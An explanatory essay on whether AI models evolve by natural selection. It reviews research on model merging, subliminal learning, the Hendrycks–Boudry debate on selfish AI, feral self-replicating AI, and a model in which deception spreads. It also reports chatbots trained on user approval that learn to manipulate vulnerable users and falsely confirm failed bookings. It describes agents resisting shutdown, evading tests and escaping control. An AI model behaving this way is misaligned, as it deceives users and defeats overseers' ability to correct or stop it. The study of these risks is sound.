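Adding real data has the same effect as immigration into a small population. If each generation includes m real examples among a much larger number of generated ones, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of the original. One real example per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity and ten keep 95%, regardless of how many generated examples there are. Rare items require more real data. To preserve an item that occurs once in 10,000 real examples, a developer needs to include at least about 10,000 real examples in every generation. The "population" here is the sample that one child model learns from, so diversity is lost without any model leaving fewer descendants than another.

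A merged model has two or more parents, but averaging their weights can dilute what each learned. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised a similar objection to Darwin's theory, arguing that if offspring were an average of their parents, each cross would halve a rare advantage until it vanished. This doesn't happen with genes because offspring inherit them whole.

Gilestro found that dilution matters when the parents' specialised skills are hard to learn. On easy tasks, a model merged from three small specialists scored 0.65 overall, compared with 0.59 for the best specialist. On hard tasks, with a larger base model, the merged model only matched the best specialist at 0.41, while a system that kept the specialists separate and sent each question to the right one scored 0.50.

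Repeated merging did more damage. In the six-generation experiment, lineages that merged with one another every generation ended with an accuracy of 0.27, compared with 0.80 for lineages that never merged. Lineages that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier reached 0.66. Other tests showed that two models merge badly if they have learned conflicting conventions, such as when one answers a kind of question with "yes" or "no" and the other answers it with "1" or "2". Gilestro compares such pairs to separate species that cannot produce healthy hybrids. Disagreement between the parents' answers predicted how badly a merger would turn out, but the distance between their weights did not. Conflicting conventions don't explain when the repeatedly merged lineages collapsed, however, because one group collapsed before the conflicting skills were introduced.

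These experiments are more informative about inheritance than about selection. In the main experiment, every lineage continued into the next generation, so none had higher fitness than another. Gilestro then added selection by replacing the weakest lineage with a copy of the strongest after each generation. Among lineages that never merged, final accuracy rose only from 0.796 to 0.804. The small gain is unsurprising because every lineage was eventually trained on the same six skills.

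### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model trained on a teacher's output can pick up traits that the output does not mention. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. The preference passes the test for copying because the researchers change the teacher and the same change appears in the student.

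Nief and colleagues found the effect in several more cases but found it fragile. In one test, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when training and testing used the same opening instruction. When the test omitted that instruction, the share was only 12.9%. The effect was strongest with adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when training could change all the weights. Nief and colleagues therefore regard it as an artefact of fine-tuning with adapters.

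Later results suggest that subliminal learning is not confined to close relatives, though *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a possible reason. A trait corresponds to a particular direction in a network's internal activity, and the direction found in one model also helped explain the numbers produced by a close relative, but not those produced by an unrelated family. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer even between models with different architectures. If this holds more widely, model families could acquire traits from one another without anyone merging them or intending the transfer.

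Transmission is inexact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that students may acquire traits related to the teacher's as well as the original one. Repeated transmission also doesn't usually strengthen a trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which seven traits weakened or held steady over successive rounds of training. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. A trait that weakens each time it passes to a new model can become common only if models that have it leave more descendants, or if people keep reintroducing it.

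### Missing parents and missing offspring

Family trees omit much of what passes between models, including the methods that companies borrow from one another. Dalla Riva considers such borrowing harmless because it speeds up the spread of successful features without changing which ones succeed. But it also makes unrelated models more similar, so similarity is weaker evidence that two models are related.

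A company may also train a model's successor from scratch. Laufer and colleagues count two sizes of Qwen1.5 as the starting points of separate families, because neither is listed as the other's parent. In Cebrian's data, about 60% of the models that handle images and text had no recorded parent. A successor trained from random weights can still inherit its predecessor's training recipe and data, and Dalla Riva counts this as heredity. In that case the recipe is the replicator, like the drawings that car engineers revise each year, and the model is a product made from it.

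In *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, Kruijssen (2026) makes the more basic objection that "heritable variation is not naturally present in modern AI systems". A single model does not generate variants of itself, training pushes models with the same objective towards the same solution, and developers rarely produce offspring by combining parameters. Kruijssen proposes deliberately mutating the weights of a group of models so that some will suit the environment if it changes. In simple simulated problems, the mutated group contained the best model after about 80% of changes.

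The objection is correct about models trained for one purpose on the same data. But developers fine-tune models for many purposes, and the resulting models differ in ways that their descendants partly inherit. This variation counts even though people supply it, and lineages can evolve without combining parents, as bacteria do. The objection still has some force, because the variety might not last without people who want different things from their models.

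The evidence for selection is weaker than the evidence for heredity and variation. Download counts can't supply the missing evidence, because a downloaded file may never be copied or modified again. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the most downloaded model was an explicit-image detector, but the model with the most recorded children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Recorded children are a better measure of reproduction, though they omit private fine-tunes and also reflect luck and publicity.

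## Whether selection by humans produces self-serving traits

Even if some AI models leave more descendants than others because of features that their descendants inherit, it is unclear which features would spread. Selection has produced parasites, such as tapeworms, but also animals that help humans, such as sheepdogs. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection among AI systems will favour selfish ones.

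### From competition to selfishness

The argument's first premise is that competition between companies and between countries weakens AI safety measures, so natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) will probably be selfish.

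Hendrycks supports the first premise by arguing that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. He expects many different agents, because armies, companies and individuals want different things from AI. He calls heredity "retention", and it requires only that developers copy an older model, imitate it, or reuse its design and training data. Fitness differs because some designs spread further than others, which he illustrates with web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users as Google's Chrome improved, and Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

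"Fitness" here means how widely a system spreads, including by imitation, which is a looser definition than the usual one, expected number of offspring. A chatbot with a hundred million users would be very fit in this sense even if nobody ever built another model from it. The looser definition weakens the argument only somewhat, since suppliers usually keep developing a product that sells, and rivals copy it.

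In one hypothetical scenario, competition between companies leads to AI agents that behave badly. Companies give their agents goals along with constraints, such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company tells its agent only not to get caught. That agent can do everything a law-abiding one can and more, so it will sometimes earn more money. Other companies copy this approach. Meanwhile the agents make few visible mistakes, and companies that still check every decision fall behind those that have stopped. Eventually AI systems design their own successors, and a generation may last minutes instead of years. A careful developer cannot prevent any of this alone, because other developers' less constrained agents would outcompete its own.

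Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads the agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. The lancet liver fluke, for example, is a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat both. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. By the same logic, an AI agent that persuaded its supervisors that off-switches make it unreliable, or that became essential to a power grid, would tend to stay in use longer than one that was easy to replace.

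Altruism can evolve, mainly when it benefits relatives or when others return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that these conditions would protect people from AI that surpassed them at everything, because such a system would not be related to us and would have little use for our favours. He doesn't consider a bad outcome inevitable. Global coordination could end the competition on which selection depends, and he also proposes constraints on what agents can do and institutions that reward cooperation.

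### The example of dogs

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions. Dogs vary in temperament, puppies inherit some of it, and people decide which dogs breed. Owners often kill dogs that attack people, or at least keep them from breeding, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness. Many breeds are meek and obedient as a result. Some fighting dogs are vicious, but only because their breeders wanted them to be.

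On this reading, "natural selection" changes its meaning between the two premises. The broad sense covers any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, including breeding. AI development may well qualify, but natural selection in this sense does not generally produce selfishness, since dogs are a counterexample. The narrow sense covers only blind selection, in which nobody chooses the traits. Blind selection does tend to produce selfishness, but meeting Lewontin's conditions does not show that AI undergoes it.

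Hendrycks's reason for ignoring the difference between natural and artificial selection, given in an appendix, is that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Godfrey-Smith also holds this view. Boudry and Friederich agree that populations can evolve equally well under either kind of selection, but the kind of selection greatly affects which traits evolve. For example, falcons and pigeon fanciers both affect which pigeons leave offspring, but only the fanciers favour pigeons with fan-shaped tails.

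Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. Control is a matter of degree, since even most house cats choose their own mates. AI models are domesticated as long as people decide which versions to build, release and withdraw. They would become feral if they copied themselves without human supervision. Domesticated systems can still be very dangerous. An army could, for example, breed them as weapons by building ever more lethal versions and keeping the best ones.

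The phrase "selfish gene" adds to the confusion. Dawkins called genes selfish as a metaphor for the fact that a gene persists if it causes more copies of itself to exist. Such a gene can make an animal generous. A bee may die defending its hive, for example, because its death helps relatives that carry the same genes. The metaphor can also be applied to breeding, but Boudry and Friederich consider it gratuitous to say that cocker spaniels' genes manipulate people into copying them by producing floppy ears, because people's taste in dogs already explains the ears. If helpful models have more descendants, whatever makes them helpful is also "selfish" in Dawkins's sense, but this implies nothing about whether the models have selfish goals.

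Boudry and Friederich would call an AI system selfish in the ordinary sense if one of its unconditional goals were to continue existing, regardless of what its designers wanted. To have such a persistence goal, a system needs some understanding of what it is and how it came about, which a chess program lacks.

An AI system might recognise what people were selecting for and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that only a system that was already selfish would have a motive to pretend, so the pretence cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good answer if the deception is deliberate, but selection can also produce behaviour that defeats the selector without any prior selfishness. Ofria's digital organisms, which had no motives at all, passed a test by stopping their replication during it. Boudry and Friederich point out that in AI models such behaviour would have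 to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

### What the market selects for

People may also fail to get the traits they want because no single person does the selecting. Many companies compete, and the result may suit none of them. Hendrycks thinks competition has already eroded safety, and cites the shift from programs whose rules people could read to neural networks that nobody fully understands.

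Boudry and Friederich answer that competition favours whatever customers and the law reward, which may be safety, and they cite the history of two other risky technologies. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers, regulators and courts punish unsafe airlines. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious failures in the airline's security, the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Early critics of nuclear power predicted that competition would wear down safety standards, but nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it supplies.

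They consider two reasons why AI might differ from nuclear reactors. A reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, such as losing coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI system could cause harm in ways that no regulator has listed. Engineers also understand reactors much better than neural networks. They reply that neither difference gives selfish systems an advantage. Breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing what genes were, and their crops occasionally turned out poisonous, as some potatoes did, but the breeders were still guiding selection.

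The comparison with airlines shows that competition need not erode safety, but it is weaker evidence that competition will make AI safer. When an aeroplane crashes, everybody soon knows which airline was responsible, and the victims include its customers. If an AI agent earns more for its owner by misleading people outside the company, the company's customers may never find out or may even benefit, so they have less reason to switch suppliers.

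Despite their criticism, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would evolve animal-like drives, including resistance to being switched off, if they reproduced on their own and competed for computing power over many generations. They add that even AI systems that escaped human control might plan their own evolution, since a superintelligent system would be unlikely to rely on trial and error to improve itself. Selection would then be deliberate, but directed by the AI systems rather than by people.

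### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026, virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, AI researcher Luc Steels and theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. They define "evolvable AI" as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In their abstract (reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*), they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. These correspond closely to domestication and ferality. Developers who repeatedly vary a prompt or a model and keep the best version are breeders, while the populations in Tierra form an ecosystem.

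In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers their objections one by one. The most important one concerns what breeders select for. People have bred animals and plants for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which hardly affect whether people can control them. AI developers select for intelligence, and people can control other animals because they are more intelligent. Human control over AI could therefore weaken even if no developer ever favoured a disobedient model, just as Price's prospector collected silver while selecting for gold.

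Boudry replies that chess programs have improved for decades, and now far surpass any grandmaster, without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example shows that ability can increase without any desire to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent that writes software and uses the internet has skills that would help it evade control if it acted against its operators. The three researchers' objection concerns this ability to evade control as well as the desire to do so, and chess programs are poor evidence about the ability.

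Another objection is that nobody has central control over models whose weights are public. Anyone can copy and modify them, which the three researchers consider more like ecology than animal husbandry. A developer may select for docility, but a social media platform may then prefer versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may prefer versions that are good at attacking computers. Boudry answers that thousands of uncoordinated breeders also produced the medieval varieties of crops and dogs. Breeders with different aims select for different traits, which makes it less likely that all lineages would converge on selfishness. He accepts that people may breed harmful models, as tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive, but attributes the harm to human intentions, which may settle who is to blame but does not reduce the harm.

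The two sides also classify the Darwin Gödel Machine differently. This system improves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write software. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. The three researchers think it brings AI closer to an ecosystem scenario, because the agents improve the coding skills that produce further agents. Boudry points out that an agent's chance of having offspring depends mainly on its scores on two coding benchmarks, which people chose, so he counts the process as breeding. He is right that people do the selecting, but the agents increasingly produce the variation.

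### If some systems did escape

Boudry thinks it plausible that self-replicating AI will get loose at some point, by accident or because somebody releases it. He also accepts the three researchers' warning that attempts to remove it could make it hardier, much as antibiotics have produced resistant bacteria. Suppose a program has 999,000 ordinary copies and 1,000 copies of a variant that hides. If each security sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the variant's, two sweeps leave about 100 ordinary copies and 250 of the variant, so most of the surviving copies are hard to find.

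He expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have kept pace with each other for decades, and parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. Well-behaved AI systems could help hunt down feral ones. The three researchers are less confident that a response would come in time. A press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, calls for absolute and centralised human control over the reproduction of AI. It also notes that evolvable AI could improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. In an example from the PNAS paper, reported by Stuff South Africa, a language model predicts what it needs to replicate and survive, then finds suitable code and adds it to itself.

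A reader commenting on Boudry's essay observed that feral animals differ from wild ones. Feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets, but they still wag their tails and lick people more often than they bite. A feral AI lineage might likewise start with the docility its developers had selected for. That docility would probably decay, as the unselected parts of Hintze's replicators did, unless it helped the systems leave more copies.

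### The exchange in PNAS

In July 2026, PNAS published a short version of Boudry's objections as a commentary. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend their view that breeding could fail even while people remain in charge. As AI systems become more complex, developers will have to judge them by their behaviour, as a breeder judges an animal, and behavioural tests can easily miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if a model fails badly once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. Over ten million conversations with users, the same model would fail badly about a hundred times.

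Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that until recently breeders also had to judge by appearances. That is true, but their mistakes spread slowly. A dog with a dangerous flaw could bite only a limited number of people, and its puppies took a year or more to grow up. Developers can run the same faulty weights on thousands of machines within a day.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that an AI system able to deceive people, however it acquired that ability, would have leverage over them and might use it to gain the means to replicate. Boudry objects that language models only appear to deceive, because they continue text in the style of the people who wrote their training data. In biology, deception benefits the deceiver's genes. A moth whose wing pattern fools birds leaves more offspring, even though it doesn't understand the deception. Boudry argues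 that a deployed language model gets no such benefit, because its propagation does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

However, whether a model's propagation depends on fooling people is an empirical question. Boudry himself argues that developers retrain models that behave deceptively and select against deception in later releases. If so, deception already affects which models have descendants. Developers can only select against deception they notice, so a model that conceals a fault from its testers may leave more descendants than it otherwise would, even if it doesn't want anything.

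Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is close, citing tests in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting or copied themselves by exploiting security weaknesses. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but think the abilities could lead to an ecosystem scenario. Selection needs heritable variation as well as copying. A reader of Boudry's rejoinder pointed to another incident, in which OpenAI systems escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. This was a serious loss of control over the systems' behavior, but going feral would also require a loss of control over their reproduction.

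In their original paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry replied that the coronavirus behind the COVID-19 pandemic came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, whereas people have controlled the reproduction of AI from the start. Müller and colleagues answered that they had meant instead that the possible routes to a new pandemic were known in advance and that stricter regulation could have restricted them. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route before 2020, and expects it to be just as hard to foresee which feral AI systems would cause trouble.

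The rest of the exchange concerns how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and would plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm. During the pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more of them. Even so, he agrees with Müller and colleagues that releasing self-replicating agents into the wild should be banned.

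### A model in which programs design their successors

Domestication is easiest to picture when people select the parents and the variation among the offspring is random. Much of the variation in future AI may come from the systems themselves. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this case. People control the computing resources and decide how much to give each program's descendants, while the programs decide what those descendants are like. In each generation,

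yₙ(t+1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

where yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, fₘ is its fitness, meaning the resources that people allocate to its descendants, and Qₙₘ is the probability that m designs program n as its successor. The sum runs over all possible parents. People control f but not Q. A mutation in DNA can be reversed by a later one, but Harris assumes that designs are so varied that no program ever recurs, so the population moves outwards along the branches of a tree.

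Suppose the first program in lineage A has a fitness of 2 and designs successors as good as itself. The first program in lineage B has a fitness of only 1.5, but all its successors have a fitness of 3. If each lineage starts with one unit, they grow as follows.

| Generations | Lineage A | Lineage B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 43% |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 53% |
| 3 | 8 | 13.5 | 63% |
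| 10 | 1,024 | about 29,525 | 97% |

Anyone who compared the two original programs would prefer A. A leads by 2 to 1.5 after one generation, but B leads by 4.5 to 4 after two. Long-run success depends on the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a lineage multiplies in each generation over a very long time. A's exponent is 2. B's is 3, because B grows by a factor of 1.5 × 3ᵗ⁻¹ over t generations, and the t-th root of this approaches 3 as t increases. Harris proves that a part of the population with a higher exponent than all the rest takes over.

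Average fitness rises from 1.75 to about 2.43 in the first generation. By the Price equation, selection contributes only about 0.04 of this increase. The remaining 0.64 is due to design, since it comes from the difference between lineage B's first program and its successors. The ability to design good successors spreads even though nobody scored the original programs on it. Lineage B would have died out, though, if people had funded only the better of the two original programs.

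In this model, average fitness can fall indefinitely if each program designs a worse one. To rule this out, Harris adds a condition called locking, under which every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy of itself that can only produce further copies. These copies preserve the fitness their lineage has reached. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest value the programs can reach, and locked copies come to make up almost the whole population. Similarly, lineages that had stopped mutating took over among Hintze's weight-copying programs.

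Programs with high fitness are not necessarily good for people. Harris shows that if usefulness has limits and varies smoothly with fitness, average usefulness settles at the level typical of the fittest programs. But if a single bad program could do unlimited damage, a population of otherwise excellent programs could still be disastrous on average. This supports Müller and colleagues' concern about rare failures.

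When people judge programs by impression, a program can gain resources by being capable or by misleading its judges. Harris shows that evolution favours both capability and deception if deception adds to the fitness that capability provides. For example, suppose two equally capable programs pass on all their traits, but one has a fitness of 2 and the other has 2.2 because it exaggerates its results. The deceptive lineage grows by 10% relative to the honest one each generation, and after 25 generations it is almost eleven times as large.

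Deception can evolve this way under domestication, since people control the resources throughout. The programs do not need a goal of persisting. But the model assumes that deception is rewarded and does not show it. If evaluators usually caught the exaggeration and cut the program's resources, the honest lineage would outcompete the deceptive one. The programs in the model also cannot communicate or adapt their designs to what people do.

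Harris suggests allocating resources by performance on a well-defined task rather than by human judgement. This would remove the advantage of flattering an evaluator, but an objective test can also be misleading. Ofria measured replication speed objectively, and his organisms still passed by behaving differently during the test.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

Whether breeding counts as natural selection is a matter of definition, as Boudry and Friederich say, and so is part of the dispute about selfishness. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates Hendrycks's argument, counts an AI system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves many people without work, even if it has no idea what a human is. By that standard, a combine harvester would also be selfish. Boudry and Friederich would call neither selfish, but the two sides could still agree on every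 fact about automation. The definition matters when an argument switches from one meaning to another, because evidence that AI systems displace workers doesn't show that they will resist being switched off.

It is also partly a matter of definition whether a language model without a stake in the outcome can "deceive", and whether thousands of people modifying public weights are breeders or part of an ecosystem. In a further letter in PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose that existing risk assessments also examine how far an AI system and the software around it can evolve.

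The factual disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same words:

- **Intelligence and control.** Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect models to become harder to control as developers select for intelligence, and Boudry does not. Comparing successive models for how reliably people can correct or stop them would help to decide this.
- **Rewards for bad behaviour.** Hendrycks expects deceptive and loosely constrained agents to do better in the market. Boudry and Friederich expect customers, regulators and developers to reject them. The relevant measurement is whether such models leave more descendants than honest ones of equal ability.
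- **Distance from ferality.** Both sides agree that AI reproducing without supervision would be dangerous, but they disagree about how soon it could happen. The answer depends on whether models can copy themselves on well-defended computers and produce working variants there.
- **Containment.** Boudry expects defenders to keep feral AI in check, as they have with computer viruses. That record is less informative about systems that could redesign themselves faster than defenders respond.

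## Chatbots that learn what pleases users

Boudry argues that a deployed language model gets no benefit from fooling people, because its propagation does not depend on fooling them. We can test that claim on chatbots that learn from their users' approval. Suppose users click a thumbs-up button when a chatbot agrees with them, and the company trains it on those clicks. The chatbot will agree more often, users may come back more often, and the company will have more reason to keep it in service. The chatbot's learned tendency to agree then helps keep it in use, but that tendency is an evolutionary trait only if it also passes to the chatbot's descendants.

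### The equation that learning shares with selection

A chatbot can answer the same message in many ways, each with some probability. If a user shows it a weak poem, for instance, it might flatter the user or point out the faults. Exponential weighting, also called Hedge, is a simple learning rule that adjusts these probabilities after each round of feedback:

pᵢ′ = pᵢ exp(ηrᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(ηrⱼ)

pᵢ is the probability of response i before the round, pᵢ′ is its probability afterwards, rᵢ is the approval it receives, and η is the learning rate. Dividing by the sum over all responses keeps the probabilities adding up to 1.

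Biologists describe how types spread in a population with the replicator equation, which has the same form. When generations are separate, the equation is pᵢ′ = pᵢwᵢ/w̄, and Frank derives the Price equation from this step. If wᵢ, the fitness of type i, equals exp(ηrᵢ), the two formulas are identical. As the steps become very small, both approach the continuous version given in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019). In that version, a type's share grows at a rate equal to the share times the difference between the type's payoff and the average payoff.

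Suppose flattery has an approval of 0.8 and correction 0.5, both start with a probability of one half, and η is 1. Since exp(0.8) is about 2.23 and exp(0.5) about 1.65, flattery's share after one round is 2.23/(2.23 + 1.65), or 57%. Each round multiplies the odds of flattery over correction by exp(0.3), about 1.35, so after ten rounds the odds are 20 to 1 and flattery's share is 95%.

Developers usually train chatbots with other methods, many of them based on the policy gradient, which matches the replicator equation only approximately. In both exponential weighting and the policy gradient, each response has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Exponential weighting adds ηrᵢ to the score. Hennes and colleagues show that, in the simplest case, the policy gradient adds ηpᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where pᵢ is the response's probability and r̄ is the average approval.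 Subtracting the average would make no difference by itself, because it would shift every score equally, but the factor pᵢ makes the adjustment small for already rare responses.

| | Exponential weighting | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery's share after one round, from 50% | 57% | 54% |
| Flattery's share after ten rounds, from 50% | 95% | 79% |
| Rounds until flattery passes 50%, from 1% | 16 | about 180 |

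In biological terms, the fitness of a response under the policy gradient depends on how common the response already is. Hennes and colleagues showed this in a coin-matching game in which the opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The policy-gradient learner was slow to switch to tails because by then it hardly ever played them. They removed this dependence with a one-line change to the algorithm. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes software for research on games, equates the modified algorithm with the replicator equation in discrete steps.

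In a large neural network, the match is even looser because all the responses depend on the same weights. Training a chatbot to praise poems may therefore also change what it tells people about their business plans.

### Whether a rewarded response is a replicator

In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), the psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that consequences select behaviour within an animal's lifetime much as they select genes over many generations. When a rat presses a lever in slightly different ways, for example, the ways that are followed by food become more frequent.

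David Hull, who defined the replicator and the interactor, developed the idea with the immunologist Rodney Langman and the behaviour analyst Sigrid Glenn in *A General Account of Selection* (2001). They described selection as repeated cycles of replication, variation and interaction with the environment, in which the interaction determines what replicates. They held that genetic evolution, the immune response and learning from consequences all fit this description. They acknowledged that animals do not pass on what the immune response and learning produce.

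A chatbot in training seems to fit it too. Random sampling supplies variation, users supply the interaction, and training makes approved responses recur. Such responses can even pass the test for copying. Suppose a chatbot happens to call a poem "luminous", the user approves, and after training it calls other poems luminous. If it had first said "radiant", the later replies would have said "radiant" too. The change in one response appears in later ones, as happened with the texts that Hintze's networks memorised and reproduced.

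On the other side, training changes one set of weights without making another, and the shared equation does not imply that anything reproduces. Bayes's theorem, for example, has the same form as the replicator equation but can be applied to things that don't reproduce. A detective can use it to update the probability of each suspect's guilt after a new clue, multiplying each probability by how likely the clue would be if that suspect were guilty, then dividing by the sum of the results.

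A probability is also different from a number of individuals. A population of a hundred that is 57% flatterers contains 57 of them, whereas a chatbot with a 57% chance of flattering is one thing with a disposition, and it flatters nobody if nobody writes to it. Two flattering replies usually resemble each other because the same weights produced both, not because one was copied from the other. An earlier reply can affect a later one only through training, and by the time the later one is produced, thousands of other replies and all the text the network originally learned from have also influenced the weights, so no single reply is the parent of any other.

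A rewarded response is therefore at best a marginal replicator, and only while training continues. Anyone who calls it a full replicator must still identify the population, which would be the responses competing within the chatbot, as antibodies compete within an animal's body. The chatbot itself undergoes what Lewontin called transformational change, which has not yet altered the share of flattering chatbots in the world.

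### Selection among learners that change their users

Some training methods do copy weights. In population-based training, a developer trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals the algorithm ranks them, replaces the weights and settings of the worst 20% with those of the best 20%, and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. With 20 learners, the top four each become two, the middle twelve continue uncopied, and the bottom four disappear. The learners have fitness in the biological sense, and the copies inherit what their parents learned.

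In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether this kind of selection would favour learners that changed their users. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. If each prediction counts only when it is made, ordinary training doesn't reward the recommender for changing its audience, because the benefit comes later.

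They began with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round, so always cooperating averages half a point more per round than always defecting (0 versus −½). Each agent learned only from the current round's reward, which favours defection, and agents that trained alone almost always defected. With population-based training and a large population, agents often cooperated, because those that happened to cooperate scored higher later and the algorithm copied them. This occurred even when the algorithm copied agents after every round, since an agent that cooperates now has probably just cooperated and is collecting the reward for it.

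Cooperation here is an evolved trait in the full sense, because the learners differed in it, their copies inherited the weights behind it, and it increased the number of copies. Krueger and colleagues also removed this advantage by moving the agents among several copies of the game, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever agent arrived next. Cooperation then fell to nearly the level of agents that trained alone.

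They then simulated a news service. Showing an article to a reader made that type of reader more interested in the topic, and types that disliked what they saw used the service less. The audience typically narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and both the readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, however, those that underwent selection changed their readers more only when accuracy was above 60%. Moving the recommenders around did not help this time.

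Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations would change readers, and tested only whether selection would speed up the change. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about real news services, but it does show that copying the best-scoring learners can favour an effect on people that no individual learner's training rewards.

### Training on the approval of simulated users

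Four years later, a second experiment examined learning from approval without selection among learners. Williams, Carroll and colleagues describe it in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, and other language models supplied the users' approval or disapproval. After each round of conversations, an algorithm altered the model to make approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the altered model was used in the next round.

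There were four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved if the model supported them. It began to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The tool for booking tickets always failed, and users could not see this. They tended to disapprove when the model mentioned an error, so it began to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
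- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful and were happier afterwards if they did. The model began to omit the drawbacks.
- **Politics.** Users asked questions that revealed their opinions. The model began to agree strongly with even the most extreme ones.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The same training also made models from another family, Gemma-2, much more harmful, including the largest, which has 27 billion weights.

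Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging their drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user, and only the gullible or dependent kind approved of harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were of this kind, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else suitable advice. It still did so when the users' descriptions did not call them gullible.

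An invented example may make this less surprising. In it, 2% of users are gullible, and they approve of encouragement 90% of the time and good advice 40% of the time. Everyone else approves of encouragement 20% of the time and good advice 80% of the time. Giving everyone good advice gets an average approval of 79.2%, and giving everyone encouragement gets 21.4%. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it prefers gets 80.2%. That is only one percentage point better than good advice for all, but a network that can distinguish the groups can also adjust its responses to each almost separately. Encouragement gets more approval from gullible users whatever the other 98% prefer. If the gullible group were smaller, the main effect would be that the model had fewer examples to learn from.

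Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. In the therapy setting, harmful behaviour hardly fell even when up to three quarters of the training examples came from safety datasets. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the false confirmations in the booking setting, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Ofria's digital organisms also evolved a new way to replicate fast after he blocked the first.

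The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. When only 2% of users were gullible, the difference disappeared.

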